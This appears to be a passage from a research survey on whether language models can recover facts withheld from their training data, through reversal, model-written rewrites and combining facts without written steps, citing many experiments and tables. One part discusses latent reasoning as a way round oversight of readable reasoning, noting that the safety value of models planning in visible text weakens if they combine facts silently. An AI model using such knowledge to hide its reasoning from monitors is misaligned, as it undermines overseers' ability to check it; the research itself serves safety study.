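| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

(BERT is an older kind of model that looks in both directions. The left-to-right model reads a copy of the sentence with blanks and then has to write the sentence out in full.)

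Reversal therefore requires training the model to predict the source when it cannot simply copy it. This was not quite enough for BERT on the abstract symbols, where Coda-Forno and colleagues tried every combination. BERT succeeded reliably only when the blanks sometimes covered the source and sometimes the other entity.

Coda-Forno and colleagues next examined the activations, the numbers inside the network from which each model produced its answers. The activations for "A is B" and "B is A" were no closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts, as they should have been if the model had learned one fact that it could use in either direction. The researchers also trained a linear classifier to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. In the left-to-right model, the classifier could not distinguish this step from a jump to an unrelated fact, and in BERT it mostly confused it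 with a jump to another fact about the same source. Both findings suggest that the models store two entries, although a linear classifier cannot rule out a more complicated connection.

This doesn't contradict Jeon and colleagues, who describe shared storage. Their model uses the same link from B to A whether B is on the left or the right. The link from A to B is a different number, Y_BA, which the model learns from different blanks. On both accounts, a model that answers in both directions has been trained in both.

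Relying on the reversal curse to keep a fact withheld therefore means relying on a gap in the model's training. Whether that gap exists depends on word order in the training documents and on the training objective, which a developer can change for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Implications that a model writes out

Language models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning a Gemini model on a set of documents with placing the same documents in its prompt. They then combined the two methods by having a model read the documents in its prompt and write out what follows from them, and adding that text to the training data.

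On the invented celebrities, they gave the model a description and compared the probabilities of four names. With the documents in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After ordinary fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, which is worse than guessing, because it consistently gave higher probabilities to names it had seen as answers in training. This is expected if a model must be trained to predict a name before it can give that name as an answer. Fine-tuning with the added inferences worked about as well as putting the documents in the prompt.

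The inferences came from two kinds of prompt. The first contained a single sentence and instructions to rephrase and reverse it, so "trillips are taller than zax" also yielded "zax are shorter than trillips". The second contained the whole training set and instructions to list everything that followed from a chosen document combined with the rest. Only the second kind can combine facts from different documents.

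Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger test, with 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. They replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words so that the model could not rely on earlier knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on reversals. They suggest that related facts can help. For example, if the articles mention that eagles have wings, this helps connect eagles with birds even when no sentence gives the connection in the right order. Real subjects have plenty of related facts, so results on isolated facts about celebrities may exaggerate the reversal curse. Adding inferences to the training data improved results further, in many cases beyond what the model achieved with the articles in its prompt. But when the articles said only which larger category a category belonged to, the model remained poor at inferring the rest.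 Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models.

An earlier method, described in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024), had the same aim. The researchers prompted a Llama model with 7 billion weights to write statements that followed from a document or contradicted it, then fine-tuned the model on a consistent set of these statements. After training on facts such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model could name the child of a given parent 48.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. The gains were smaller on invented people, from 3.7% to 10.7% for facts that put the name first and from 3.0% to 15.7% for those that put the description first. The general prompt did not mention reversal, and Akyürek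 and colleagues note that a prompt designed for the test could easily have reproduced every answer.

In another experiment, the model was taught changed facts and asked questions that depended on them. For example, if the British prime minister is now Rishi Sunak, the prime minister's wife is Akshata Murthy. With ten changes, fine-tuning on the changes alone gave 0.7% accuracy. Accuracy was 41.7% when the model first wrote down related facts it already knew and then drew conclusions from those facts and the changes together. With 1,000 changes, the best version of this method reached only 15.4%, compared with 4.1% for fine-tuning alone.

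Later work also uses this kind of text. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), a model reads a passage and lists implications that follow "directly or indirectly", and the passage and up to 30 of these implications become training text. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) includes prompts for paraphrases in several formats, followed by a list of implications. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses model-written text in pretraining. It treats each document as one of many possible expressions of an underlying concept, and trains a model to write more documents about the same concept.

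Golovneva and colleagues mention several earlier proposals to pretrain on paraphrased text. None of this research establishes how often developers add written-out implications to the training data for their main models. Paraphrasing alone would matter less than adding implications, since 30 wordings of a fact in the same order did nothing for reversal in the original experiments. A paraphrase that happens to change the order might help.

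### Rewriting the text after filtering it

Suppose a developer removes every sentence that gives Nora Feld's birthplace and then has a model enrich the remaining text. The model combines the two sentences about the Aldous Observatory and writes "Nora Feld was born in Trieste". This puts the removed fact back into the training data, where later models can learn it without combining the two sentences themselves.

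If the model that does the rewriting learned only from the filtered data, the information bound still holds, and the rewriting increases only the usable information. Lampinen and colleagues also use the theory of Xu and colleagues to explain their results.

A writing model trained on unfiltered data is more dangerous, because its weights may already contain Feld's birthplace and it could add that while elaborating on a sentence about her career. The bound calculated from the filtered text would then no longer apply, since the writing model's weights would be a second source of information. Even an arbitrary fact like a birthday, which withholding should protect completely, could return this way. The experiment with the prime minister's wife is close to this case, since Akyürek and colleagues got their best results by prompting the model to add what it had already learned.

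None of these experiments started from a filtered corpus, so nobody has measured how much a rewriting step would restore. A rewriting model that hadn't already learned Feld's birthplace would need both sentences to infer it. Lampinen and colleagues could fit a small training set into one prompt, but trillions of tokens won't fit. A pipeline that rewrites one document at a time would miss the connection unless the model recalled the second sentence from its own training. Reversals are easier to restore because each needs only one sentence.

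The obvious precaution is to filter again after the rewriting and to use a writer trained on filtered data. The second filtering is easier because "Nora Feld was born in Trieste" is much more conspicuous than the two sentences that imply it. A developer could also run the writer only to find out what the filtered text still implies, then discard its output. Filtering again would not help against reverse training or blank-filling, which make the reverse direction available without adding any new statement for a filter to catch.

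## Models taught two separate facts and asked to combine them

Unless someone rewrites the training text, the two sentences about Nora Feld stay in separate documents, and a model has to combine them itself when asked where she was born. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested whether models can do this without writing out intermediate steps. A 2025 revision added an experiment that changed the paper's conclusion.

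The researchers invented 693 chains of three names. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The names look odd because each was meant to take up a single token. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and Hay is the bridge entity. Because the people are invented, no model could have read the answer during pretraining.

To teach the task, the training data for 450 of the chains included both facts and the two-hop question, answered once with the intermediate step and once directly. For the other 243, the data included only the two separate facts, which implied the answer to the two-hop question without stating it. Each question-and-answer pair came in 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 pairs. The researchers fine-tuned four models on these pairs: Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

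### Two new facts in separate documents

All four models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step, as in "Russ's spouse, Hay, was born in Showing", but they scored at chance when they had to answer directly. The researchers could also compare probabilities for the two open models, and throughout training the correct city was about as improbable as a random one from the test set.

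The models could reproduce both premises on request but still recovered about 0 bits of information about the conclusion, which is the kind of failure that would count in the case of Nora Feld. They had seen direct answers for 450 other chains, so lack of practice doesn't explain the failure. When the researchers trained Llama without the written-out examples, or on the separate facts alone, direct answers stayed at chance and written-out answers became much less accurate.

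When a fact is withheld but its premises remain in separate documents, the model's difficulty combining them protects the fact only if the model has to answer immediately. If it can first write the name that links the premises, the protection is lost. A company that runs the model on its own servers could monitor or block that step, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can let the model write freely.

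### Two new facts in one document

Balesni and colleagues then put both facts of a chain into the same training document: "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." After this training, Llama could answer some of the held-out questions directly. It could also do so without fine-tuning when both facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts from ten other chains.

The researchers count both results as latent reasoning, but they also suggest a simpler explanation for the first. "Showing" comes after "Russ" in the same document, so next-token training can teach the model to expect "Showing" after "Russ" without going through Hay. This should work only in that order, because if the document gave the birthplace first, "Showing" would come before "Russ" and the reversal curse would apply.

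Other text between the two facts could weaken the effect. A few words about the couple's height and love of climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the right city was still somewhat more probable than a random one.

Suppose a profile of Nora Feld says that she was born in the city where the Aldous Observatory stands and, in the next sentence, that the observatory is in Trieste. Training on this profile could link Feld to Trieste directly, even if the developer has deleted every sentence that names Trieste as her birthplace. But the profile is also easier to catch, because even a filter that checks one document at a time can detect that it reveals her birthplace.

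### One new fact and one familiar fact

The experiment that changed the paper's conclusion used only one invented fact per question. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, is Scala. They then asked for the release year of her favourite language, a date the model had to know from pretraining. The experiment used 17 sets of about 20 such facts and 63 kinds of two-hop question.

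Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and correctly answered about 65% of the questions about real things such as Scala. It correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. Assuming it rarely got a two-hop question right without knowing the second fact, it combined the facts in roughly 30% of the cases where it knew both. Accuracy varied widely between subjects.

The researchers argue that no shortcut could produce this result, which is nearly right. A model could hardly guess Scala from a person's name, but it might guess some countries that way. In another of their examples, the same Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname.

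The experiment followed the design of *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), which had tried the new fact as both the first and the second step of the inference. After training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the open model OLMo-7B could infer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. After training on "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", it could infer who is mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The paper's test was more lenient, because the model only had to rank the right answer highly among a set of options, not produce it. Success also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

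This result is more worrying for withholding than the one with Russ and Hay, because a withheld fact about a real subject will probably have premises that involve well-known things, such as common chemicals or standard laboratory methods. If Feld's observatory is famous and a model has learned its location from hundreds of documents, a single retained sentence connecting Feld to it might sometimes be enough for a direct answer.

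### Does the second lookup come too late?

One possible cause of the failures is the order of the layers. A forward pass goes through them once, and the model has to identify Hay before it can look up where Hay was born. If only the early layers store the birthplace, and the model identifies Hay after those layers, it can't go back to them to look up the birthplace.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found this sequence in six open models with about 7 to 70 billion weights. They tested real facts with queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To find out what a model had computed by a given layer, they copied its internal state from that layer into another prompt, where the model generated a name and description of whatever the state represented.

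In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity (here John Lennon) first appeared at layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and the final answer appeared at about layer 14. When the model knew both facts but failed to combine them, the bridge entity appeared later, at about layer 12. In two of the six models, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases.

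Biran and colleagues then tried a repair they call back-patching. They took the internal state from a later layer and inserted it into an earlier layer in a second run, so that it passed through the layers in between again. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and on which word's state they moved. The figures are generous, because a query counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. But the successes came mostly from moving the state to an early layer, as the explanation predicts, so luck is unlikely to account for most of them.

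If layer order is the obstacle, a model needs a second copy of each fact. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, compare two ways of answering "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" A system that can consult the same memory f twice computes

f(f(Bob, mother), boss).

A transformer can't return to f within a forward pass, so it has to compute

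f₂(f₁(Bob, mother), boss),

where f₂ holds the same facts in later layers. They trained small models on such questions and measured how much each could store. When the models answered directly, the results fitted the usual capacity of about 2 bits per weight best if every fact counted twice. With written steps, the results suggested that one copy was enough.

Fine-tuning a pretrained model seems to create both copies. Feng and colleagues kept some of OLMo's 32 layers fixed while teaching the model new facts, then tested it on two-hop questions. The table gives the average rank of the right answer, where 0 means it always came first.

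| Layers kept fixed | New fact needed first | New fact needed second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

With either group of layers fixed, the model still recalled the new facts perfectly but lost the ability to use them in one of the two positions. The early layers serve the first lookup, and the late layers serve the second.

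Balesni and colleagues tested layer order more directly by trying to force the model to store the marriages in earlier layers than the birthplaces, the order it would need to combine them. The model still couldn't combine the facts about Russ and Hay without writing out the intermediate step. This counts against layer order as the full explanation, though layer order may well be why some queries about real people fail.

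### Does the bridge entity have the wrong form?

The researchers hypothesize that the model fails because it represents Hay differently as output and as input. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to form an internal state that makes "Hay" likely as the next token, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to start from "Hay" as an input token. Nothing in this training requires the two representations to be alike. A model that answers directly forms only the output representation, but recalling the birthplace depends on the input one. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then reads "Hay" as input.

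This could also explain why Scala works as a bridge. The word appears in each role in a great many pretraining sentences, so the two versions have had many opportunities to become similar. But the experiment doesn't show whether the familiar bridge entity or the familiar fact makes the difference, since Llama had learned both Scala and its release year in pretraining. Teaching a model two invented facts about Scala, in separate documents, would help distinguish these explanations. The revision doesn't explain the difference.

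The researchers also tried to make the model form the bridge entity internally, by adding a second term to the training loss:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux.

L_LM is the usual next-token loss, and c sets the weight of the extra term, L_aux. In one version, L_aux was small if the model's output step would turn an internal state into "Hay". In the other, it was small if the state resembled the vector that represents "Hay" as input. The second version is close to a direct test of the mismatch because it trains the model to represent the bridge entity in its input form.

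Neither version helped. The extra loss reached zero on the training questions, but the models did not learn to form the right bridge entity on the held-out ones. The experiment therefore did not show what would happen if they had, so the failure does not count against the mismatch explanation, though it does make an easy fix look less likely. The researchers acknowledge that the extra term also did not reward the model for using Hay in a second lookup.

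Later experiments in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) give more direct evidence of the mismatch. The experiments used eight-layer models trained on symbolic facts. On two-hop questions, the lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers had not learned to look anything up from it. When the models learned single facts, the lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers learned only to turn it into an output token.

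Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the same single facts, presented as internal states instead of tokens. This substantially improved performance on the combinations that had failed, even though the extra training contained no two-hop questions. Running the same layers twice also worked. The two causes of failure are hard to separate in these models, because the upper layers lacked both the fact and the ability to start from the bridge entity's internal form. OLMo's late layers could use new facts in the second position, presumably because pretraining had already trained them to start from internal forms.

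Zhang and Chen (2026) found in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that running the layers twice was not enough to combine two facts, at least on the data they built. They therefore converted the bridge entity into the form of an input token before the second run. Two of their three designs then answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When they trained a model to predict every token, as developers train language models, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the model still recalled both facts. Ordinary training may therefore not preserve the benefit of the conversion.

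### Why the "curse" went out of the title

The 2024 version concluded that language models lack a general ability to combine facts without writing out their reasoning, and compared this to the reversal curse. It also suggested that this limit could help safety, because AI agents that cannot reason silently would have to plan in text that people can read. The result with Scala contradicts the general claim, since a model that combines separately learned facts even 20% of the time has some ability to do so. The revision dropped the original title and warned against two opposite mistakes in interpreting such experiments.

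The failure with Russ and Hay may be partly spurious, meaning that the artificial experiment makes the models look less capable than they are. The models learned about these people through brief fine-tuning, and each bridge entity appeared in only two facts and at most one two-hop question, which may be too little to make combining facts worthwhile. But fine-tuning can't fully explain the failure. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and found 97% accuracy on single facts but almost zero accuracy on two-hop questions about people who had never appeared in a combined context.

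A spurious success occurs when a model appears to combine facts but has memorised the answer or found a shortcut. A model may complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" just because her name often appears near the song's. To screen for this, Biran and colleagues also tried "The spouse of Imagine is" and discarded the query if the answer was still Yoko Ono, but such checks can't detect every spurious success. On their questions, the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, scored 0% on about half the categories when it answered directly. Balesni and colleagues suspect that it succeeded in the other categories because some training documents contain both facts.

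Tests on real facts probably overstate the risk that a model will work out a withheld fact, because the model may have read the conclusion somewhere, whereas a developer who withholds a fact will have removed the sentences that state it. Tests on wholly invented facts probably understate the risk, because the bridge entity of a real withheld fact is often familiar to the model. The Scala experiment comes closest to the real situation because its conclusion appears nowhere in the training data and the model knows the bridge entity well.

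Its figure of 20% comes from a single model with 8 billion weights, and the revision says it is unclear how the ability changes with size. Allen-Zhu (2026), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, found that the ability was only beginning to emerge in the largest training runs, also at 8 billion weights. Far larger models do better on known facts. According to the forum post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly without writing out any steps. Some of those correct answers may be spurious successes, but a developer should not assume that 20% is the limit.

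## What pretraining data must contain before facts combine

Researchers can train a model only on facts about a small invented world to make sure that it has not seen the answer to a two-hop question in training. Models in such experiments learn to combine facts without writing out the steps, but they usually need to be trained on a great many facts that are already combined.

Here, a combined fact answers a two-hop question without naming the bridge entity. For example, "Barack's wife was born in 1964" combines the single facts "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" without naming Michelle, the bridge entity. A single fact is isolated if the training data contain no combined fact built from it.

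### Memorising first, combining much later

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) linked 2,000 made-up entities with 40,000 random facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all of these facts and on up to 18 combined facts for each single fact, but left 5% of the single facts out of the combined ones.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on data with 7.2 combined facts for every single fact. The model had memorised this data after about 14,000 steps, but it could then answer at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions, even when it had seen both facts in other combinations. After roughly 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on these questions was almost perfect. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

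The ratio of combined to single facts determined how soon accuracy on new questions jumped. At 18 to 1, the model reached 96.7% on these questions before it had finished memorising. A larger world with the same ratio made no real difference.

Wang and colleagues explain this by how much the model has to store. At 7.2 to 1, memorising everything means storing about 314,000 facts. A model that can combine facts needs to store each single fact at most twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper layers, for a maximum of 80,000. Training slowly moves the model towards the solution that stores less, and each additional combined fact adds to the amount to be memorised.

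Accuracy on questions about isolated facts was still zero after 2 million training steps. The upper layers held copies only of facts that had served as the second step of some combination, because nothing in training required copies of the others. When the researchers made the upper and lower layers share weights, the model learned to combine isolated facts, though slowly.

Comparisons were easier. A model that had learned to say which of two people is older could do so even for people it had never seen in a comparison. It looked up both ages at the same time, in the same layers, so it needed only one copy of each. Isolation therefore protects against chaining facts, but not against every inference that combines two facts.

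### The second fact is the one that needs practice

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used almost the same artificial world but also tested questions that mix an isolated fact with a practised one, meaning a fact that appears in other combinations. The model first memorised its training data, then learned to combine practised facts in new ways. Much later, it learned to combine an isolated fact with a practised one, but only when the isolated fact came first.

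| First fact | Second fact | New two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Learned after long training |
| Isolated | Practised | Learned later still |
| Practised | Isolated | Not learned |
| Isolated | Isolated | Not learned |

Zhang and colleagues later found the same pattern. Ye and colleagues also found that a model could not use a fact as the second step of a combination when the fact had appeared in combinations only as the first step. The more often a fact had served as the second step, the sooner it became usable.

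The third stage appeared when 80% of the single facts were practised, but not when 50% or 30% were. It also appeared in a model with 1.5 billion weights, but fluctuated a good deal.

This asymmetry may explain why Llama could combine a new fact about an invented person with the release year of Scala, but could not combine two new facts about Russ and Hay. In the Scala questions, the new fact came first, and the second fact had presumably appeared in many combinations in pretraining text. For Russ, the second fact was Hay's birthplace, which had appeared only on its own in the model's training data. The experiments of Feng and colleagues fit this explanation less well, because OLMo could also use a new fact in the second position, though not as reliably as in the first.

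### Deleted facts that the model recovered

A model can also infer a deleted single fact from combined facts that remain in its training data. Suppose a developer deletes "Russ is married to Hay" but keeps "Russ's spouse was born in Showing", along with other sentences that name Hay as somebody's spouse or friend. Ye and colleagues ran an experiment of this form, and the model began to supply the deleted facts correctly at about the time it learned to combine practised facts. When they deleted all the single facts behind the combinations, the model recovered some of them early in training but later lost them.

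Wang and colleagues got a similar result with comparisons. They removed 2,000 values, such as particular people's ages, which made up a tenth of the total. For each missing value, they left about 54 comparisons with known values, which can be enough to determine it. For example, someone older than an 11-year-old and younger than a 13-year-old must be 12. The model inferred most of the missing values, although its training never required it to. It was right on 99.3% of new comparisons between two entities whose values were both missing.

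This is consistent with the information bound, because the remaining text still determined the deleted facts. To withhold a fact, a filter must therefore catch statements of its consequences as well as statements of the fact itself, at least when the text contains dozens of them. In both experiments the model trained on a tiny world for a very long time, so it is hard to extend the result to a fact with only a few hints in web text.

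### Longer chains need far more examples

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many training questions models need to learn longer chains, such as the four-hop question "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of Jennifer's instructor?" They trained small GPT-2 models on every individual fact and a sample of questions with direct answers, then tested them on the remaining questions. The table shows the smallest number of training questions they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy.

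| Facts in the chain | 250 entities, 10 relations | 500 entities, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 2,000,000 |

In the larger world, the model's accuracy on four-hop questions jumped from 6.3% after training on one million of them to 100% after two million. Two million is only an eighth of the possible four-hop questions, so the model had not memorised the answers.

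Models need so much data mainly because relations can be chained in so many ways. With 20 relations there are 20⁴, or 160,000, four-step sequences. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough. Teaching short chains first also cut the number of questions needed for four hops from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing short and long chains together helped much less.

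Longer chains also took more of the model's layers, because it looked up the intermediate entities one after another, each deeper than the last. Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case and if what the model attends to does not depend on the starting entity,

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where L is the number of layers, k the number of facts in the chain, p the bits of numerical precision, d the width of the model and H the number of attention heads per layer. The bound shows that depth must eventually grow with k, but it is very loose. For a model as small as theirs, with 16-bit numbers, it doesn't require a second layer until the chain has more than a million steps. The evidence that depth matters for chains of realistic length comes from the experiments.

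A model is therefore much less likely to infer, by latent reasoning, a withheld fact that follows only from a chain of four or five others than Nora Feld's birthplace, which follows from two. Ordinary text surely contains fewer worked examples of long chains than of short ones.

### Two populations of invented people

Karmim and colleagues studied the question in English instead of symbols. They invented 100,000 people with the same kinds of details as Allen-Zhu and Li's, and gave each one a friend and an enemy. They split the people into two halves, with no friendships or enmities between the halves. The training text included five differently worded biographies of each person, but combined facts only about people in the first half, the exposed people.

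They tried nine kinds of additional text. Some were ordinary sentences, and others were database-style records, which list a person, a relation and a value. Some named the bridge entity, such as Delia Crane in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", and others omitted the name. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on two-hop questions about three quarters of the exposed people. The table gives the exact-match accuracy of a model with 124 million weights on the remaining exposed people and on the unexposed half.

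| Text added to the biographies | Exposed, single facts | Exposed, two-hop | Unexposed, single facts | Unexposed, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Single facts as records | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Sentences, bridge unnamed | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Sentences, bridge named | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Records, bridge unnamed | 96% | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Records, bridge named | 97% | 2% | 37% | 2% |
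| Records, both kinds | 98% | 69% | 48% | 1% |
| Sentences, both kinds | 89% | 68% | 79% | 1% |
| Sentences and records, both kinds | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |
| All formats | 98% | 71% | 80% | 1% |

Naming the bridge entity every time did not help, probably because once "Delia Crane" appears in the text, the model can predict "Ashford" from her name alone, so it isn't trained to combine facts. In some runs, two-hop scores for unexposed people were low partly because the model could no longer recall their biographies, but the model trained without any added text could recall them and still failed. A Llama-style model of the same size showed the same pattern, with a best score of 78% for exposed people and 2% or less for the others.

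The success with exposed people may not show that the model combined facts. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but they describe nothing that kept the answers out of pretraining, where a sentence like "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" states the answer outright. In the best run, the model could name a person's friend only 60% of the time, yet it answered 76% of the two-hop questions. It may have represented some friends internally without being able to name them, but recall of the combined sentences seems at least as likely. The researchers themselves suspect that the added text taught associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. The added text did not cover three-hop questions, and accuracy on them never rose above 2%.

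The result for unexposed people is more robust, and it matters for withholding because withholding a fact also removes statements that combine it with other facts, as was the case for the unexposed people.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that pretraining data must include people in combined contexts before a model can combine facts about them. They tested models with 124 to 774 million weights (the larger ones without the added text), using fully synthetic prose and only two relations between people. They leave open whether long real documents, in which related facts naturally occur together, could have the same effect as deliberately combined ones.

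### A way around the missing combinations

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) found that a model can use a fact as the second step of a two-hop question even if it has only seen that fact in isolation. The experiment used a smaller version of Wang's world, with 200 entities, and repeated each individual fact with a meaningless placeholder in front. This moved the fact one position later, to where the second step of a two-hop question would be. Accuracy on questions made entirely of isolated facts rose from near zero to 100%, with no change to the model's design.

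The practised facts also needed the same placeholder treatment, presumably so that the model would process both kinds of fact alike, and the training data still had to contain combined facts of some kind. An identity bridge, similar to the sentences that helped small models reverse facts, did not work as a substitute for combined facts. In a world of the original size, accuracy on isolated facts began to rise but had not reached 100% when training ended.

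Transformers therefore do not always need combined examples of each particular fact. It is doubtful that ordinary text could have the same effect as the placeholder, because Karmim's biographies already gave each person's details in shuffled order and at many positions, and facts about unexposed people still did not combine.

Changing the model's design can also help it combine facts. Wang and colleagues did this by sharing weights between layers, and Zhang and colleagues did it by running the same layers twice. According to Venuto and Venuto, the models in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), which run the same layers repeatedly, combine facts that were isolated in training and can follow longer chains if they run more loops. A developer might adopt such a design simply to get better reasoning, but it would also weaken the protection for isolated facts.

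### How much practice web text gives

None of this establishes how often real training data combine facts. Ye and colleagues argue that combined facts are probably more common in real text than isolated ones, and that most entities appear in rich contexts, but they offer this as a plausible assumption and did not measure it.

*Canon Layers at Scale*, Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, gives some indirect evidence. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, mostly to compare designs, and gave them what may be the simplest two-hop question. The prompt contains three people's birth years, followed by statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of" without writing anything first. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

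Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. When the prompt gave a birth year directly, all the models reported it at least 99% of the time.

Because the facts are in the prompt, this tests combining rather than recall, so a missing second copy in the upper layers cannot explain the result. The models had read a trillion tokens of good web text and had barely learned to take two steps at once. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary text is full of useful practice, or at least suggests that the practice takes effect slowly. In experiments by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights but trained on about 15 times as much text, could sometimes combine two facts from its prompt. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but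 more training is a likely reason for the difference, and the much higher scores of recent large models also suggest that more training helps.

Allen-Zhu advises developers to put two-hop examples into pretraining data well before the first trillion tokens, because he expects the skill to be hard to add later. These examples would supply practice that web text seems to lack. His experiments do not test whether practice on facts in a prompt would carry over to facts in the weights.

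### Which withheld facts this protects

If the asymmetry holds in large models, an obscure second premise protects a withheld fact. Nora Feld can be completely unknown, because an isolated fact works as the first step, but the training text must already have used the Aldous Observatory's location as a second step for a model to combine the two. Suppose one document says that Ivo Brandt works at the observatory and another says that he works in Trieste. The second document combines Brandt's employer with the employer's location, without naming the observatory. A famous observatory would have hundreds of such documents about its staff, visitors and discoveries, and an obscure one might have none.

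A model answering directly would have more trouble producing a dangerous procedure that ends in an obscure detail, such as the conditions for a rare reaction, than one that begins with an obscure substance and ends with a well-known property of a common chemical. This is an extrapolation from small models and invented worlds, and it applies only when the model doesn't write out its steps.

A developer also can't easily find out which case applies. Filters select documents by subject, so they would miss a document about Brandt's career, which isn't a dangerous subject. A search for the observatory's name would miss it too, because the combined fact leaves out the observatory, which is the bridge entity.

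## Recent large models combining known facts without written steps

The models trained on invented worlds were small, and most had no other training data. Commercial models are far larger, and their training data repeats well-known facts across a huge variety of text. The ability of these larger models to combine such facts without writing out the steps was weak in 2022 and has improved quickly since.

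### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. They called the share of known pairs of facts that a model failed to combine the compositionality gap:

gap = (both halves right, whole question wrong) / (both halves right).

Suppose a model can answer both halves of 400 out of 1,000 questions, and answers 240 of those 400 correctly as a whole. It fails on the other 160, so its gap is 160/400, or 40%. The gap leaves out the remaining 600 questions because the model lacks at least one of the facts it would need to combine.

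A model might know both facts needed to answer each of 400 questions and fail on 160 of them, while a larger model might know both facts for 800 questions and fail on 320. The gap would be 40% for both, but the larger model would have combined 480 pairs of facts instead of 240. So a gap that stays constant as models grow does not mean that withheld facts stay equally hard to infer.

The gap persisted up to the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured it in newer models on four tasks, including giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3, with 1 billion weights, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion. Most of the improvement came among the smaller models, and the largest did no better than the one with 70 billion weights. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%.

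Khandelwal and Pavlick also examined how a 3-billion-weight Llama reached its correct answers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer to show which words score highest there. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers first. But the director did not appear at all when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, even when the year was right.

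The model may have represented the director in a form that the logit lens can't read, or it may have learned to link the film directly to the year. In the second case, we can learn little about withheld facts from its success, since a direct link has to come from training text that connects the two.

### Questions without shortcuts

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for each of the two steps separately in Llama 2. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first step, they replaced "Superstition" with another song, such as "Thriller", and compared how strongly the model's internal state indicated the name Stevie Wonder. The indication was stronger with the original song about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

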